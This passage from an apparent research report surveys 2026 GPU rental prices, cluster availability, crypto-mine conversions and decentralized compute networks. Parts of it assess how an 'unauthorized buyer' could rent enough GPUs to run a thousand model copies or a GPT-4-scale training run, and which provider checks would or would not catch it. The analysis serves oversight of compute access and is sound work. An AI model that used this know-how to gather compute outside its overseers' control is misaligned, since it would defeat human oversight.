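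Some prices fell in November. On November 24, Ornn's H200 price was $6.53, about 16% below its high for the month, and the newer B300 was 24% below its mid-October high. 自由時報 also reported, citing an unpublished SemiAnalysis note, that SpaceX had cut its asking price for small Blackwell clusters from at least $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12. New Street Research, quoted in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), saw this as SpaceX bringing small customers' prices closer to what large customers already paid, not as a collapse.

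EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said rents were falling for deployments of up to about 5,000 GPUs and rising for some tightly connected clusters. SpaceX rents out GPUs, so he has an interest in denying that demand is weak. If he is right, running many separate copies of a model is getting cheaper while training a large new one is getting more expensive.

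The H100 rented for $2.95 on November 28, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which puts the H200 at $6.88, the B200 at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85. The only figure from a December report is for the B300. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) cites a US rate of $7.19 from the tracker Liquid Compute, down from $7.72 in October.

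The H200's price matters for running large models because its extra memory leaves room for more copies. At $6.88 per GPU-hour, an H200 node costs about $482,000 a year. If each node runs 11 to 57 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a thousand copies would cost between $8.5 million and $44 million a year. At the H100's rate of $3 per GPU-hour, the same calculation gives $4 million to $19 million.

### Why published prices disagree

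Between October 2025 and March 2026, SemiAnalysis' one-year H100 contract price rose 38%, while its composite H100 index fell 1%. The two measures differ because the company calculates them differently.

For the contract index, it surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month and takes the middle half of the prices they report. It checks the results against actual deals, including some it arranged itself. This method captures privately negotiated prices that never appear on a website, but it depends on what participants choose to report.

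The company builds the composite from prices it collects continuously from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and services that combine several sellers' offers. Each provider contributes at most one price an hour, and hyperscalers count for more in the average. The company rejects implausible jumps and temporarily reuses a provider's last price if a new one is missing. It also blends in results from its contract survey, introducing each new one gradually.

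These steps make the composite steadier but may also make it slow to reflect a shortage. A sold-out provider can leave its advertised price unchanged for months. The composite was $2.82 in mid-November, far below any hyperscaler's on-demand price in the table, even though it gives hyperscalers the most weight. It probably relies on interruptible or otherwise discounted offers, since SemiAnalysis prefers sources with changing prices to those with static price lists.

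Advertised prices and completed rentals can differ just as much. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two measures from mid-October. An index of completed neocloud rentals, which gives larger rentals more weight, stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices from 34 providers was $3.53. Discounts for large customers lower the index but don't affect the advertised median. The advertised median is therefore a better guide to what a small new customer would pay, if the advertised GPUs are available.

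Analysts also disagree about which prices move first. SemiAnalysis finds that advertised prices often follow the contract market, while Tunguz argues that short-term prices move about 90 days before contract prices. Both may be right, because Tunguz uses an index of actual rentals, which can change before providers update their price lists.

S&P Global Energy has begun publishing daily US prices that separate on-demand from interruptible rental for each of four GPU models. Exchanges plan to offer compute futures, which would let a customer lock in a price without reserving hardware. Newcomer reported that, as of early November, the futures still lacked regulatory approval and the US regulator had asked for public comment on them. For now, a customer who wants protection from price rises has to reserve capacity or pay for it in advance.

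### Costs beyond the hourly rate

Storage and data transfer add little to the cost of running a language model. Large clouds have typically charged about 2 cents per gigabyte a month for basic storage and 9 cents per gigabyte for data leaving their network. At those rates, the 600 GB of weights in Kimi K2 Thinking would cost $12 a month to store and $54 to move to another provider, about as much as two hours on an H100 node. A model's text output is so small that sending it out costs almost nothing.

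Training produces much more data. A trillion-parameter model needs 16 TB during full fine-tuning, and each saved copy of that data would cost $320 a month to store and $1,440 to move. These charges are still small compared with the cost of the nodes, which is $600 an hour.

Service terms can matter more than price. In *Preços das GPUs*, a video from Akamai, which sells cloud services, Jon Alexander warns that a poor hardware replacement policy can leave a customer offline for weeks. He also describes a seller that demanded payment within four days, although its corporate customers needed at least seven to process an invoice. The cheapest offers often include only the bare machine, so the customer must set up the software, monitor the hardware and deal with failures.

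## Can a large connected cluster be rented at short notice?

A buyer can usually rent one node quickly if a provider has stock, but renting thousands of GPUs in one connected cluster normally takes months of negotiation. For sizes in between, availability at short notice depends on the market. In early 2025 providers were competing for customers, and a year later most had nothing left to rent.

### What the network does

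In the simplest form of large-scale training, each node uses its own share of the data to calculate how the model's weights should change. No node can start the next step until all the nodes have combined their results.

Suppose 125 nodes with a total of 1,000 H100s train a model with 70 billion parameters on 4 million tokens per step. Each step takes 6 × 70 billion × 4 million operations, which the GPUs can complete in about four seconds at 40% utilization. The changes to the weights take up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. With standard methods, each node must send about twice that, or 280 GB, at every step.

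| Connection per node | Time to send 280 GB | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 gigabits per second, typical of a cluster | 0.7 seconds | 86% |
| 10 gigabits per second, a fast business internet connection | 3.7 minutes | 2% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 37 minutes | 0.2% |

The first row reflects what large providers offer. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) lists eight cluster networks that SemiAnalysis tested. All but one gave each eight-GPU node 3,200 gigabits per second in total, usually through one 400-gigabit link per GPU.

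A somewhat slower network does much less damage. Patel and colleagues report that if the nodes take twice as long to combine their results, utilization falls by about 10% for a model of this size and by 15–20% for a mixture-of-experts model. A buyer therefore needs a data center network, but not the best one. Some experimental training methods exchange results only once every few hundred steps, which makes slower links more usable.

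Customers also pay for reliability. Most training programs need a fixed number of GPUs, so one failed node can stop all the others. According to Patel and colleagues, even a microsecond's interruption at one network card can freeze a job, and restarting it can take half an hour. The best providers keep spare nodes and replace a broken one within about 90 seconds. Someone who rented 125 nodes from 125 owners would have no shared pool of spares and no single company responsible for repairs.

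Hardware can be hard to connect even for the company that owns it. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX struggled with communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link its Colossus 1 data center to its others. SpaceX rented the facility to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

Inference can also benefit from fast links, although it can run without them. Commercial services often process inputs on one group of GPUs and generate responses on another, which lowers the cost per token but requires moving a lot of data between the groups.

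### From a buyers' market to a shortage

In March 2025, Patel and colleagues described a buyers' market with more than 100 providers and GPUs widely available. Most customers had stopped signing one- to three-year contracts for H100s and H200s because they could easily find more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just said that once its new Blackwell chips shipped in volume, "you couldn't even give Hoppers away", referring to the generation that includes the H100 and H200.

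By March 2026, it was almost impossible to rent Hopper GPUs for any length of time. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity was sold out for every GPU type. Customers who already had on-demand machines kept them despite price increases. When SemiAnalysis looked for eight nodes of H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none available, and most said that no contracts for these chips were about to expire. Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single nodes.

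New hardware did little to help latecomers, because delivery dates for new Blackwell clusters had slipped to June or July and customers had already booked all the capacity due online before August or September. In Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, attributed the shortage to the long time it takes to build data centers and to other customers having already claimed the electricity available through 2026.

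Renewals kept older machines off the market. AI companies waiting for large new clusters also kept their existing ones, and some H100 contracts now run until 2028. A new customer can therefore find nothing to rent even while the total number of GPUs is growing.

Late in 2025, CoreWeave also raised its prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to sign for at least three years instead of one. Kardwell and CoreWeave both sell compute and benefit from talk of scarcity, but large buyers also described shortages. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that she spent a lot of time "trying to find any last-minute compute available" and that OpenAI was giving up projects for lack of it. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026) adds that Anthropic tightened its customers' session limits in late March and GitHub limited use of its coding assistant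 in April.

### Conflicting signs in late 2026

The shortage seemed to continue into the autumn. CoreWeave raised prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter (International Business Times Australia, *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter*, 2026). In November, its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts that the company could immediately sell all its capacity to waiting buyers but was holding some back (Gulf News, *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast*, 2026).

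New clusters were still arriving late. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Says 2027 AI Cash Crunch Will Be ‘Nuts’* (2026) reports that Iren, another neocloud, had the money it needed but pushed a year-end target back to January or February because of a customer's design change and its suppliers' schedules. SpaceX expects to start leasing out Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, in the first half of 2027.

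Other reports from late November pointed to a surplus. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which summarizes that reporting, says that server suppliers were offering discounts and faster delivery. An unnamed executive at an inference company said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30–40%. At an event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants were sellers and 23% were buyers.

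Some of those sellers were AI companies that had rented too much. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* said startups were quietly looking for tenants for their spare servers. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, reported that SpaceX was looking for new customers for a group of about 50,000 H200s from early 2027. Anthropic currently rents these chips and reportedly won't renew, although CafeF notes that neither company has confirmed this.

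Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate from June that AI chip shipments will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. New US restrictions on Chinese companies' use of data centers in Southeast Asia may also leave more chips for American customers.

The evidence of a surplus is recent and partly anecdotal, and attendance at one trading event is weak evidence about the whole market. Lower prices also don't guarantee quick access. Eugene Cheah of the startup Featherless AI, the only buyer named in the NOWnews article, got his discount of up to 20% on leases of three to five years. Still, a new customer wanting a few hundred GPUs for a month probably had a better chance in late November than in March, perhaps by taking over part of another company's lease. Very large clusters may not have become easier to get, since Musk claims that rents for some tightly connected ones are still rising.

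### What is available at each size

AWS's Capacity Blocks are the clearest example of a cluster that a customer can order without negotiating. According to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, one block can contain up to 64 nodes, and one customer can hold up to 256 nodes across several blocks. A block can last from one to 14 days, or a multiple of seven days up to 182, and customers can book it up to eight weeks ahead. AWS puts the machines close together on a fast network (AWS, 2026), so a block is a connected cluster.

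These terms are much more generous than the original ones. When AWS introduced the blocks during the previous shortage, they lasted at most 14 days and were available only for H100s in Ohio (AWS, 2023). The maximum size was the same, 64 nodes (512 GPUs).

AWS may not have a block to sell even within these limits. A customer enters a size, a duration and a range of dates, and AWS returns the cheapest matching offer. The price depends on supply and demand at that moment. If the search finds nothing, the customer has to try a smaller block or different dates.

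Even the largest block, 512 H100s for 182 days, provides much less compute than a frontier training run uses. Its 2.2 million H100-hours would cost about $13 million at AWS's October price. At 40% utilization, they would yield 3.2×10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of the compute used for GPT-4. Renting the maximum of 256 nodes for the same period would cost about $53 million and provide roughly two thirds of GPT-4's compute, or a fortieth of Grok 4's. The buyer could use all the nodes for a single run only if the separate blocks happened to share a fast network.

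Neoclouds such as Lambda also offer clusters for short periods. But these clusters have to come from capacity that long-term customers haven't rented, and SemiAnalysis finds that most large neoclouds prefer contracts of at least a year and ideally two or three.

Short-term exchanges and subleases depend even more on other customers. During the 2026 shortage, some companies divided up the clusters they had rented and sublet the parts. A sublet cluster can be no larger than the block its holder gives up, and the new tenant needs a new agreement to keep it after the original lease ends. Supply also tends to shrink during a shortage, when buyers need it most, because most holders keep their GPUs.

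The waits in this table are rough estimates for a new customer in late 2026.

| Size | Usual way to rent | Usual commitment | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node (8 GPUs) | On demand or a prepaid block | An hour on demand, a day for a block | Minutes to days |
| Tens of nodes (about 100 to 500 GPUs) | A prepaid block, a neocloud cluster or a sublease | Days to months, or a year or more at many neoclouds | Days to weeks |
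| Hundreds of nodes (about 1,000 to 8,000 GPUs) | A negotiated contract | One to three years, with a prepayment | Weeks to months |
| Thousands of nodes (more than 8,000 GPUs) | A negotiated contract, often for a cluster that the provider has yet to build | Four or five years | Months to more than a year |

SpaceX's 50,000 H200s are an exception to the last row because the cluster's more than 6,000 nodes already exist and could be available within months. Existing clusters this large come up for rent only when a very large tenant leaves. More typical deals of this size cover 24,000 to 48,000 new GPUs, and the customer helps design the storage and network.

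These differences matter much less to a buyer who only wants to run copies of a model. The roughly 90 nodes needed to run a thousand copies can be in different places, and the buyer can add them one at a time. The 800 nodes for a GPT-4-sized training run, however, have to form one cluster.

### Why a large order attracts attention

A customer can order a Capacity Block through a web page, but renting hundreds of nodes usually involves a salesperson. At experienced providers, according to Patel and colleagues, an engineer discusses the customer's technical needs, and the two sides negotiate a service agreement with a delivery date, security terms and compensation for failures. The provider then helps the customer move its data and get its software running. Over several weeks, the provider's staff are likely to learn a good deal about the customer and its plans.

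The customer may also have to commit to far more GPU time than the job needs. At $3 per H100-hour, a one-year contract for the 6,400 H100s in a GPT-4-sized run costs $168 million. The usual 25% prepayment is $42 million, about what it would cost to rent the GPUs for just the 90 days of the run. A three-year contract would cost about $500 million. The customer could try to sublet the cluster after the run, but would still owe the provider if nobody rented it.

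The provider therefore has to judge whether the customer can pay the remaining 75%. A large customer that stopped paying could seriously harm a neocloud such as CoreWeave, which has about $47 billion of debt and whose interest costs in the third quarter of 2026 were four times its operating income. CoreWeave (2026) expects to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits from customers within three months, which moves part of that risk onto them. This kind of credit review assesses whether a customer will pay, but does not by itself establish who controls the customer.

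A buyer that fails such a review has few other suppliers to try. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues considered CoreWeave the only provider besides the hyperscalers with experience reliably running clusters of more than 10,000 H100s. SpaceX has since become another large supplier. During a shortage, these companies can choose their customers, and an unknown company competes with established AI developers for the same machines. Providers with idle GPUs have more reason to accept an unknown customer, so large orders may face less scrutiny if the surplus of late 2026 lasts.

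## Did former cryptocurrency mines add capacity that anyone can rent?

Former cryptocurrency mines have added a lot of AI capacity, but most of it goes to a few large companies on leases of more than ten years. Small customers can rent about 3% of that capacity, as roughly estimated from company figures. Mining left behind specialized Bitcoin machines, GPUs that had mined Ethereum, and sites with large power connections, and AI companies mainly want the sites.

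### Old mining hardware

Bitcoin miners compete for rewards by guessing numbers. Their machines combine each guess with transaction data, run the result through a function called SHA-256 and check whether the output is low enough to win. Manufacturers build the steps of this function permanently into the chips, which makes them very fast at it and useless for almost anything else. An AI model needs chips that can multiply large tables of numbers held in memory. Bitcoin machines lack the circuits and memory for this, and software can't add them.

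Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, used a function that needed fast access to several gigabytes of memory, so ordinary GPUs mined it well. In September 2022, in a change known as the Merge, Ethereum began requiring participants to put up a deposit instead of doing computation. Owners of mining GPUs then had to sell them, mine less valuable currencies or find another use for them.

GPUs from former mines can run AI models, but mostly small ones. Many were gaming cards with 8 to 12 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on an H100. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter and fits on one card. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which fits comfortably on four H100s, would need at least 18 8-GB cards just to hold its weights.

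The connections between the cards are also poor. Mining requires almost no communication between GPUs, so miners typically attached each card to a cheap computer through a link carrying about 1 GB per second or less. An H100 can send around 450 GB per second to the other GPUs in its node. The miners' links may be fast enough for inference but not for large-scale training. Some owners now offer consumer cards through networks that use tokens for payment.

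### How CoreWeave moved from mining to AI

CoreWeave began as a cryptocurrency mining company called Atlantic Crypto. According to Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles, Michael Intrator and Brian Venturo were running a hedge fund when they bought their first GPU in 2016 to experiment with mining, and they found that a GPU could pay for itself within days. They closed the fund and started Atlantic Crypto in September 2017. The company began branching out from Ethereum in 2019, so it already had customers outside mining when the Merge ended Ethereum mining.

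CoreWeave stopped mining cryptocurrency in September 2022, according to the *Prospectus* for its March 2025 stock market listing. Its cloud revenue then grew from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024.

Old mining cards can only have contributed a little to this growth. CoreWeave spent $72 million on property and equipment in 2022, $2.9 billion in 2023 and $8.7 billion in 2024. By the end of 2024 it had more than 250,000 GPUs, and it must have bought most of them after it stopped mining. Mining gave it experience in running large numbers of GPUs, but almost all the capacity it rents out today is new.

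CoreWeave later returned to the mining industry for electricity. The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025) describes a 12-year agreement, made in June 2024, for 200 megawatts (MW) of power from Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner. By February 2025, the two companies had expanded the agreement to about 590 MW at six sites, bringing its value to $10.2 billion over the full term.

### What the Bitcoin miners now lease

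A mining site already has a grid connection, which can take a new data center years to get. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein, cited in the Turkish-language article *İki Bitcoin madencisinden yapay zekada ortaklığı*, consider this a structural advantage because it shortens construction. The miner Hut 8, for example, secured 1,000 MW of grid capacity for a site in Texas before it had a tenant.

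AI is also more profitable than Bitcoin mining. The investment firm CoinShares estimates that AI data centers earn an annual profit of about $1.5 million per megawatt, compared with $0.5 million for Bitcoin mining, according to Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Mining Faces A Shakeout*. In the second quarter of 2026, the average listed miner spent $75,500 in cash to produce a bitcoin, which was worth $58,400 at the end of the quarter. Core Scientific paid $41.9 million to cancel an order for new mining chips and was running its remaining machines only to offset the cost of electricity it had already committed to buy.

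Core Scientific, TeraWulf, Hut 8 and Cipher now lease out buildings with power and cooling, and their tenants supply the chips. IREN instead buys GPUs and rents them out, as CoreWeave does.

Core Scientific (2026) had leased out about 1,100 megawatts (MW) by July 2026, essentially all of it to CoreWeave (590 MW) and, under a new agreement, the chipmaker AMD (530 MW). TeraWulf's largest tenant is Anthropic, which signed a 20-year lease for a site in Kentucky, according to The Block's *TeraWulf's bitcoin mining revenue falls 69% as HPC leasing surges* (2026). Guberti's investor column *3 Crypto Mining Stocks To Buy Now* (2025) lists earlier leases by TeraWulf and Cipher. IREN's customers are Microsoft, Nvidia and 13 others, according to The Block's *IREN's bitcoin mining revenue drops 58% as firm plans full exit* (2026).

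| Company | Power | Tenant or customer | Length | Value over the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | 590 MW | CoreWeave | 12 years | $10.2 billion |
| Core Scientific | 530 MW | AMD | 15 years | More than $14 billion |
| TeraWulf | 401 MW | Anthropic | 20 years | $19 billion |
| TeraWulf | 168 MW | Fluidstack, an AI cloud company | 25 years | $9.5 billion |
| Hut 8, Beacon Point site | 704 MW | One company with an investment-grade credit rating | 15 years | $19.6 billion |
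| Hut 8, River Bend site | 245 MW | – | – | $7 billion |
| Cipher | – | Amazon | 15 years | $5.5 billion |
| Cipher | – | Fluidstack | 10 years, with two five-year extensions | $3 billion |
| IREN | 480 MW planned for 2026 | Microsoft, Nvidia and 13 others | Five years for Microsoft | $9.7 billion from Microsoft |

The leases with a stated size and length total about 2,400 MW, or 77% of the roughly 3,100 MW in the table. They all run for at least 12 years, and only five tenants hold them. TeraWulf also has 438 MW in operation or under construction, some of which may overlap with its Fluidstack lease. Even if all 438 MW were additional and on short leases, the long leases would make up 67% of the total. Including Cipher's contracts would raise that share.

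At the end of 2024, CoreWeave ran its 250,000 GPUs on about 360 MW, or roughly 700 GPUs per megawatt. At that rate, the 3,100 MW could power about 2.2 million GPUs, although newer chips each use more electricity and do more work with it.

Much of this capacity does not exist yet. Core Scientific was billing its tenants for 437 MW in mid-July 2026, and TeraWulf had 102 MW earning rent at the end of September. The first buildings for Anthropic in Kentucky are due in late 2027. IREN expects its AI cloud to earn more than $4 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it earned about $200 million in the third quarter, or about $800 million a year.

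### Why the leases are so long

Converting a mine for AI tenants costs far more than replacing the machines. Miners can tolerate basic air cooling and frequent power cuts because a stopped machine loses only the income from the time it is off. AI tenants usually want liquid cooling, backup power and fast networks. Core Scientific spent $798 million on property and equipment in the second quarter of 2026 and raised $4.3 billion in debt during the first half of the year.

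Lenders want evidence that somebody will pay for the building long after it opens, such as a 15-year lease to a company with good credit. If the tenant's credit is weaker, a stronger company's guarantee can make up for it, and Google agreed to support the financing of TeraWulf's site for Anthropic in this way. A customer who wants a few nodes for a month cannot offer a lender anything similar.

IREN needs commitments too, because it has to pay for the GPUs as well as the buildings. The Energy Mag reports that IREN's recent customers paid 45–55% of the GPU cost in advance. For the Microsoft contract, IREN also borrowed $3.6 billion at 6% interest. A startup with enough cash could prepay in the same way for a smaller order, but it would pay much of the hardware's price without owning any of it.

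A buyer without chips would gain little by leasing directly from a landlord. Core Scientific expects $635 million a year from its 437 MW, or about $1.5 million per megawatt. The 700 GPUs running on one megawatt would rent for $18 million a year at $3 per H100-hour. The landlord supplies only a small part of what a GPU customer pays for, and the tenant has to provide the rest.

### How much is sold in small lots?

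The landlords don't rent out GPUs by the hour, so a small customer has to rent from their tenants or from IREN. CoreWeave, the tenant with the clearest figures, earned 96% of its 2024 revenue from committed contracts, which last about four years on average, according to Quartr's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Registration Filing summary*. The other 4% came to about $77 million. The computing specialist Lockwood says CoreWeave normally sells a whole cluster for a fixed term, and customers pay 15–25% of the price in advance.

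If CoreWeave sold 4% of its 590 MW at Core Scientific's sites on demand, that would be about 24 MW. The actual figure is probably lower, because on-demand customers pay more per hour, so they account for a smaller share of GPUs than of revenue. Since 2024, CoreWeave has also begun asking smaller customers for longer commitments.

When IREN raised its year-end revenue target to $4 billion in 2026, it had contracts for about 85% of the target. The remaining 15% corresponds to 72 MW of its planned 480 MW. Large customers may have taken some of that capacity too, but some of the contracted 85% may be in fairly small orders. Besides Microsoft and Nvidia, IREN's known customers include the search company Perplexity, the robot maker Figure AI and Together AI, which rents GPUs to smaller customers.

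The two estimates total 96 MW, or about 3% of the 3,100 MW in the table. That would be roughly 67,000 GPUs once the sites are complete. The true figure could be close to zero if large customers take everything IREN has left. It could also be several times higher, because the estimate leaves out whatever Fluidstack, Amazon and Together AI rent to others. Amazon offers blocks as small as one node, but it is unknown how much of Cipher's power will go to them.

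An unauthorized buyer would need only a small share of this capacity. Running a thousand copies of a large open model takes about 720 H100s, which need around one megawatt, and 3% of this capacity would be more than 90 times that. The long leases therefore do little to prevent someone from running copies if CoreWeave, IREN or a reseller accepts them as a customer. The leases are a bigger obstacle to training, because a run the size of GPT-4's would need about 9 megawatts in one connected cluster for 90 days, and IREN and CoreWeave usually sell clusters of that size on multi-year contracts.

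The leases may also help small customers indirectly. An AI company that moves into a converted mine may need fewer GPUs from other providers, which can then rent those GPUs to someone else. How often this happens depends on demand. During the shortage of early 2026, for example, AI companies kept their old clusters.

### Small and unlisted operators

These estimates cover only publicly traded companies, which must publish accounts. Many mining sites belong to private companies or individuals, and there is no comparable record of what they have done with their power.

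Most Bitcoin mining continues. CoinShares expected listed miners to remove machines with about 4% of the Bitcoin network's total computing power in the third quarter of 2026. It described this as a large group of public companies changing their business, and argued that mining was not dying. The other 96% includes private operators and listed miners that have yet to leave. These figures don't show how many private sites will convert, but a lot of mining capacity clearly remains that could.

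Private miners face the same weak mining profits as listed ones, so they also have a reason to try AI, but they will find it harder to fund. *İki Bitcoin madencisinden yapay zekada ortaklığı* cites a consulting firm that estimates the industry needs another $50 billion to carry out its AI plans, including $21.1 billion for IREN. Since IREN still needs that much despite its contracts with Microsoft and Nvidia, a private miner with no well-known tenant is unlikely to raise much.

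A private miner could start on a much smaller scale, with a few GPU nodes in a corner of an existing building. It would probably struggle to attract a large AI company, so it might rent the nodes by the hour or list them on a marketplace. One megawatt is small for a mining site but could power about 700 GPUs. Thirty conversions of that size could therefore add about 21,000 GPUs to the short-term market without appearing in any company's public accounts. It is unknown whether this is happening on a meaningful scale. Nodes spread across so many sites would suit inference but not large-scale training.

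## How much usable capacity do decentralized compute networks have?

Decentralized compute networks advertise hundreds of thousands of GPUs, but counts that exclude idle or unverified hardware come to a few hundred or a few thousand per network. That is enough to run copies of large models on single nodes and fine-tune them, but far too little to train a frontier model. Much of the advertised hardware is gaming cards, and in one well-documented case most of it did not exist.

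### From registration to payment

The industry calls these projects decentralized physical infrastructure networks, or DePIN. The details vary, but a GPU rental usually has five steps:

1. A supplier installs the network's software and registers each machine, including its GPU model, memory and location. Some networks also require a deposit, which a supplier loses for cheating.
2. The network tests the machine, or an approved auditor inspects it.
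3. A customer submits a job, usually as a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. The network then picks a machine, or suppliers bid for the job.
4. The customer pays into escrow, and the network's software releases the money to the supplier as the job runs.
5. The network pays suppliers a bonus in its own tokens, often newly created ones.

On Akash, one of the older networks, suppliers bid for jobs. According to Akash's *GPU Rental Pricing* (2026), customers see each supplier's price, region and uptime record before choosing, and can limit a job to audited suppliers.

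Token prices can swing widely within weeks, so Akash prices rentals in dollars. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* (2026) describes the system Akash introduced in March 2026. The network uses the customer's payment to buy its token, AKT, destroys those tokens and issues credits worth the same number of dollars. The supplier later exchanges the credits for AKT at the current price. For a $100 rental with AKT at $0.50, the network destroys 200 AKT. If the price rises to $0.60 before the supplier exchanges the credits, the supplier receives about 167 AKT, and the total supply shrinks by about 33.

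A supplier may earn far more from the bonus tokens it gets for being listed than from the rent customers pay. Syndica's *Deep Dive* reports that infrastructure networks on the Solana blockchain earned $17 million in 2025, while nine such networks paid suppliers more than $100 million in tokens. The two totals cover different groups of networks, and many of the networks provide services other than compute, such as wireless coverage.

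When a network rewards suppliers in tokens, its supply of GPUs depends on the token's price. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a company that sells blockchain services, describes the danger for io.net, a large Solana-based network that originally issued a fixed number of reward tokens. When the token's price fell, suppliers earned less and some left. Service then got worse, customers left too, and the price fell further.

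### Why a claimed GPU is hard to verify

A decentralized compute network cannot directly inspect a supplier's hardware, so it relies on reports from software running on a machine the supplier controls. If the network pays for every registered GPU, suppliers have a reason to register GPUs that don't exist.

Networks usually check for fake GPUs by giving a machine work that only a real GPU could finish in time. According to IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*, in early 2024 io.net sent heavy jobs to workers it suspected were fake and banned those that could not complete them. But passing a test only shows that some GPU did the work at that moment. The same card may back more than one listing, or its owner may be using it for something else when a customer arrives. The network therefore has to keep testing, which uses GPU time it could have sold.

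Newer data-center GPUs offer stronger evidence of what hardware is present. The H100 and its successors contain a secret key, installed at the factory, that can sign a statement identifying the GPU. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's records, a process called attestation. Networks that recruit home users depend on gaming cards, which generally lack this feature.

Paying suppliers only for customers' jobs reduces their incentive to claim hardware they don't have, because a fake GPU can't complete a job. But if the network adds a bonus to those payments, a supplier may profit from posing as its own customer. Revenue is therefore better evidence of real capacity than a count of registered devices, but not proof.

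### The io.net case

In April 2024, io.net was preparing an airdrop, a free distribution of tokens to early participants, and suppliers with more GPUs could expect more tokens. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that the network had recently claimed more than 500,000 "nodes", meaning registered devices rather than eight-GPU servers. (Sybil attackers create many false identities.) After running tests, io.net said 120,000 were verified, but this figure was also inflated. Its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, finally put the number of real, active GPUs suitable for clusters at about 12,000, roughly 2% of the original count.

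Other figures from the episode measure different things. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* quotes Shadid as saying that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect. That figure counts attempts, so the network may never have listed that many. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* reports that active connections dropped from 600,000 to 10,000 after a security update. Some of the missing devices were genuine but could not rejoin until their suppliers restarted and updated their software.

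The lowest figure, 320 available GPUs, came from two critics, rargulati and Shkreli (2024), in *The real number of GPUs in io.net is a mystery*. This could be compatible with Shadid's 12,000 if most of the real GPUs were not available to rent at the time. Protos also notes suspicions that Martin Shkreli, a former pharmaceutical executive, had an ulterior motive for his criticism.

The company responded by blocking fake devices, adding firewalls and changing its security model. It has since redesigned its rewards. According to BlockEden.xyz, a system due in the second quarter of 2026 would keep suppliers' pay steady in dollars and adjust the number of new tokens to the network's revenue.

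The gap between registered and verified hardware has not closed. Own Your Mind, a small review site, says that after the attack io.net had 327,000 registered GPUs, of which only about 6,720, again about 2%, were verified and active on a given day. In April 2026, io.net was still advertising more than 320,000 GPUs. Yellow's *AI Compute Demand Is Outpacing Supply, And Crypto Networks Are Stepping In* cites company documentation for a claim of more than 100,000.

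### Advertised, verified and rented

The table compares the three networks with the most usable figures. "Own" marks a number self-reported by the network, and a dash means there is no reliable figure.

| Network | Advertised or listed | Verified | Data-center grade | In use | Paid revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | 334 GPUs (average, first quarter of 2026); 249 (June 2026) | – | Some H100s and A100s (own, November 2026) | 84 GPUs (first quarter of 2026); 119 (June 2026) | $253,250 (first quarter of 2026) |
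| io.net | More than 320,000 GPUs (own, April 2026) | About 6,720 a day (undated, after April 2024) | "Tens of thousands" ready for clusters (own, undated) | – | More than $20 million a year (own, early 2025) |
| Aethir | 430,000 "containers" (own, April 2026) | – | – | 340 million container-hours (own, third quarter of 2025) | $39.8 million (own, third quarter of 2025) |

Akash is the smallest of the three and the easiest to check, because a public blockchain records its rentals. Its capacity fell by 57.5% in the first quarter, from about 790 GPUs to 334, according to figures from the research company Messari reported by TokenPost. Messari gives utilization as 33.7%, although 84 GPUs in use out of 334 is 25%. Akash claimed an average of 60% for 2025. The June count, from IndieBuidl's personal blog post *Akash Network AKT* (2026), implies utilization of 48%.

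Akash's entire revenue for the quarter would have been enough to rent about 39 H100s around the clock at $3 an hour each. Some of that revenue came from CPUs, so its GPU revenue alone would have covered fewer. Javed explains in *Akash Network* (2026) that the $5 million in spending the company celebrated that quarter was the total since the network began.

Aethir's numbers are much larger and harder to interpret. Aethir (2025) reported 435,000 containers, 340 million compute hours and $39.8 million in revenue for the third quarter of 2025. If every container was available all quarter, customers used about 35% of the available hours, but in November 2025 Aethir reported average GPU utilization of about 95%. The two figures could be consistent if the 95% figure covers only part of the hardware.

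Revenue per hour, a more informative measure, is $0.12. That is between Akash's listed prices of $0.06 for an RTX 3060, an old gaming card, and $0.16 for a more powerful RTX 3090. Aethir also serves cloud gaming, so a typical "container" is probably much less powerful than an H100. The same revenue would have paid for about 6,000 H100s at $3 an hour, or 9,000 at $2.

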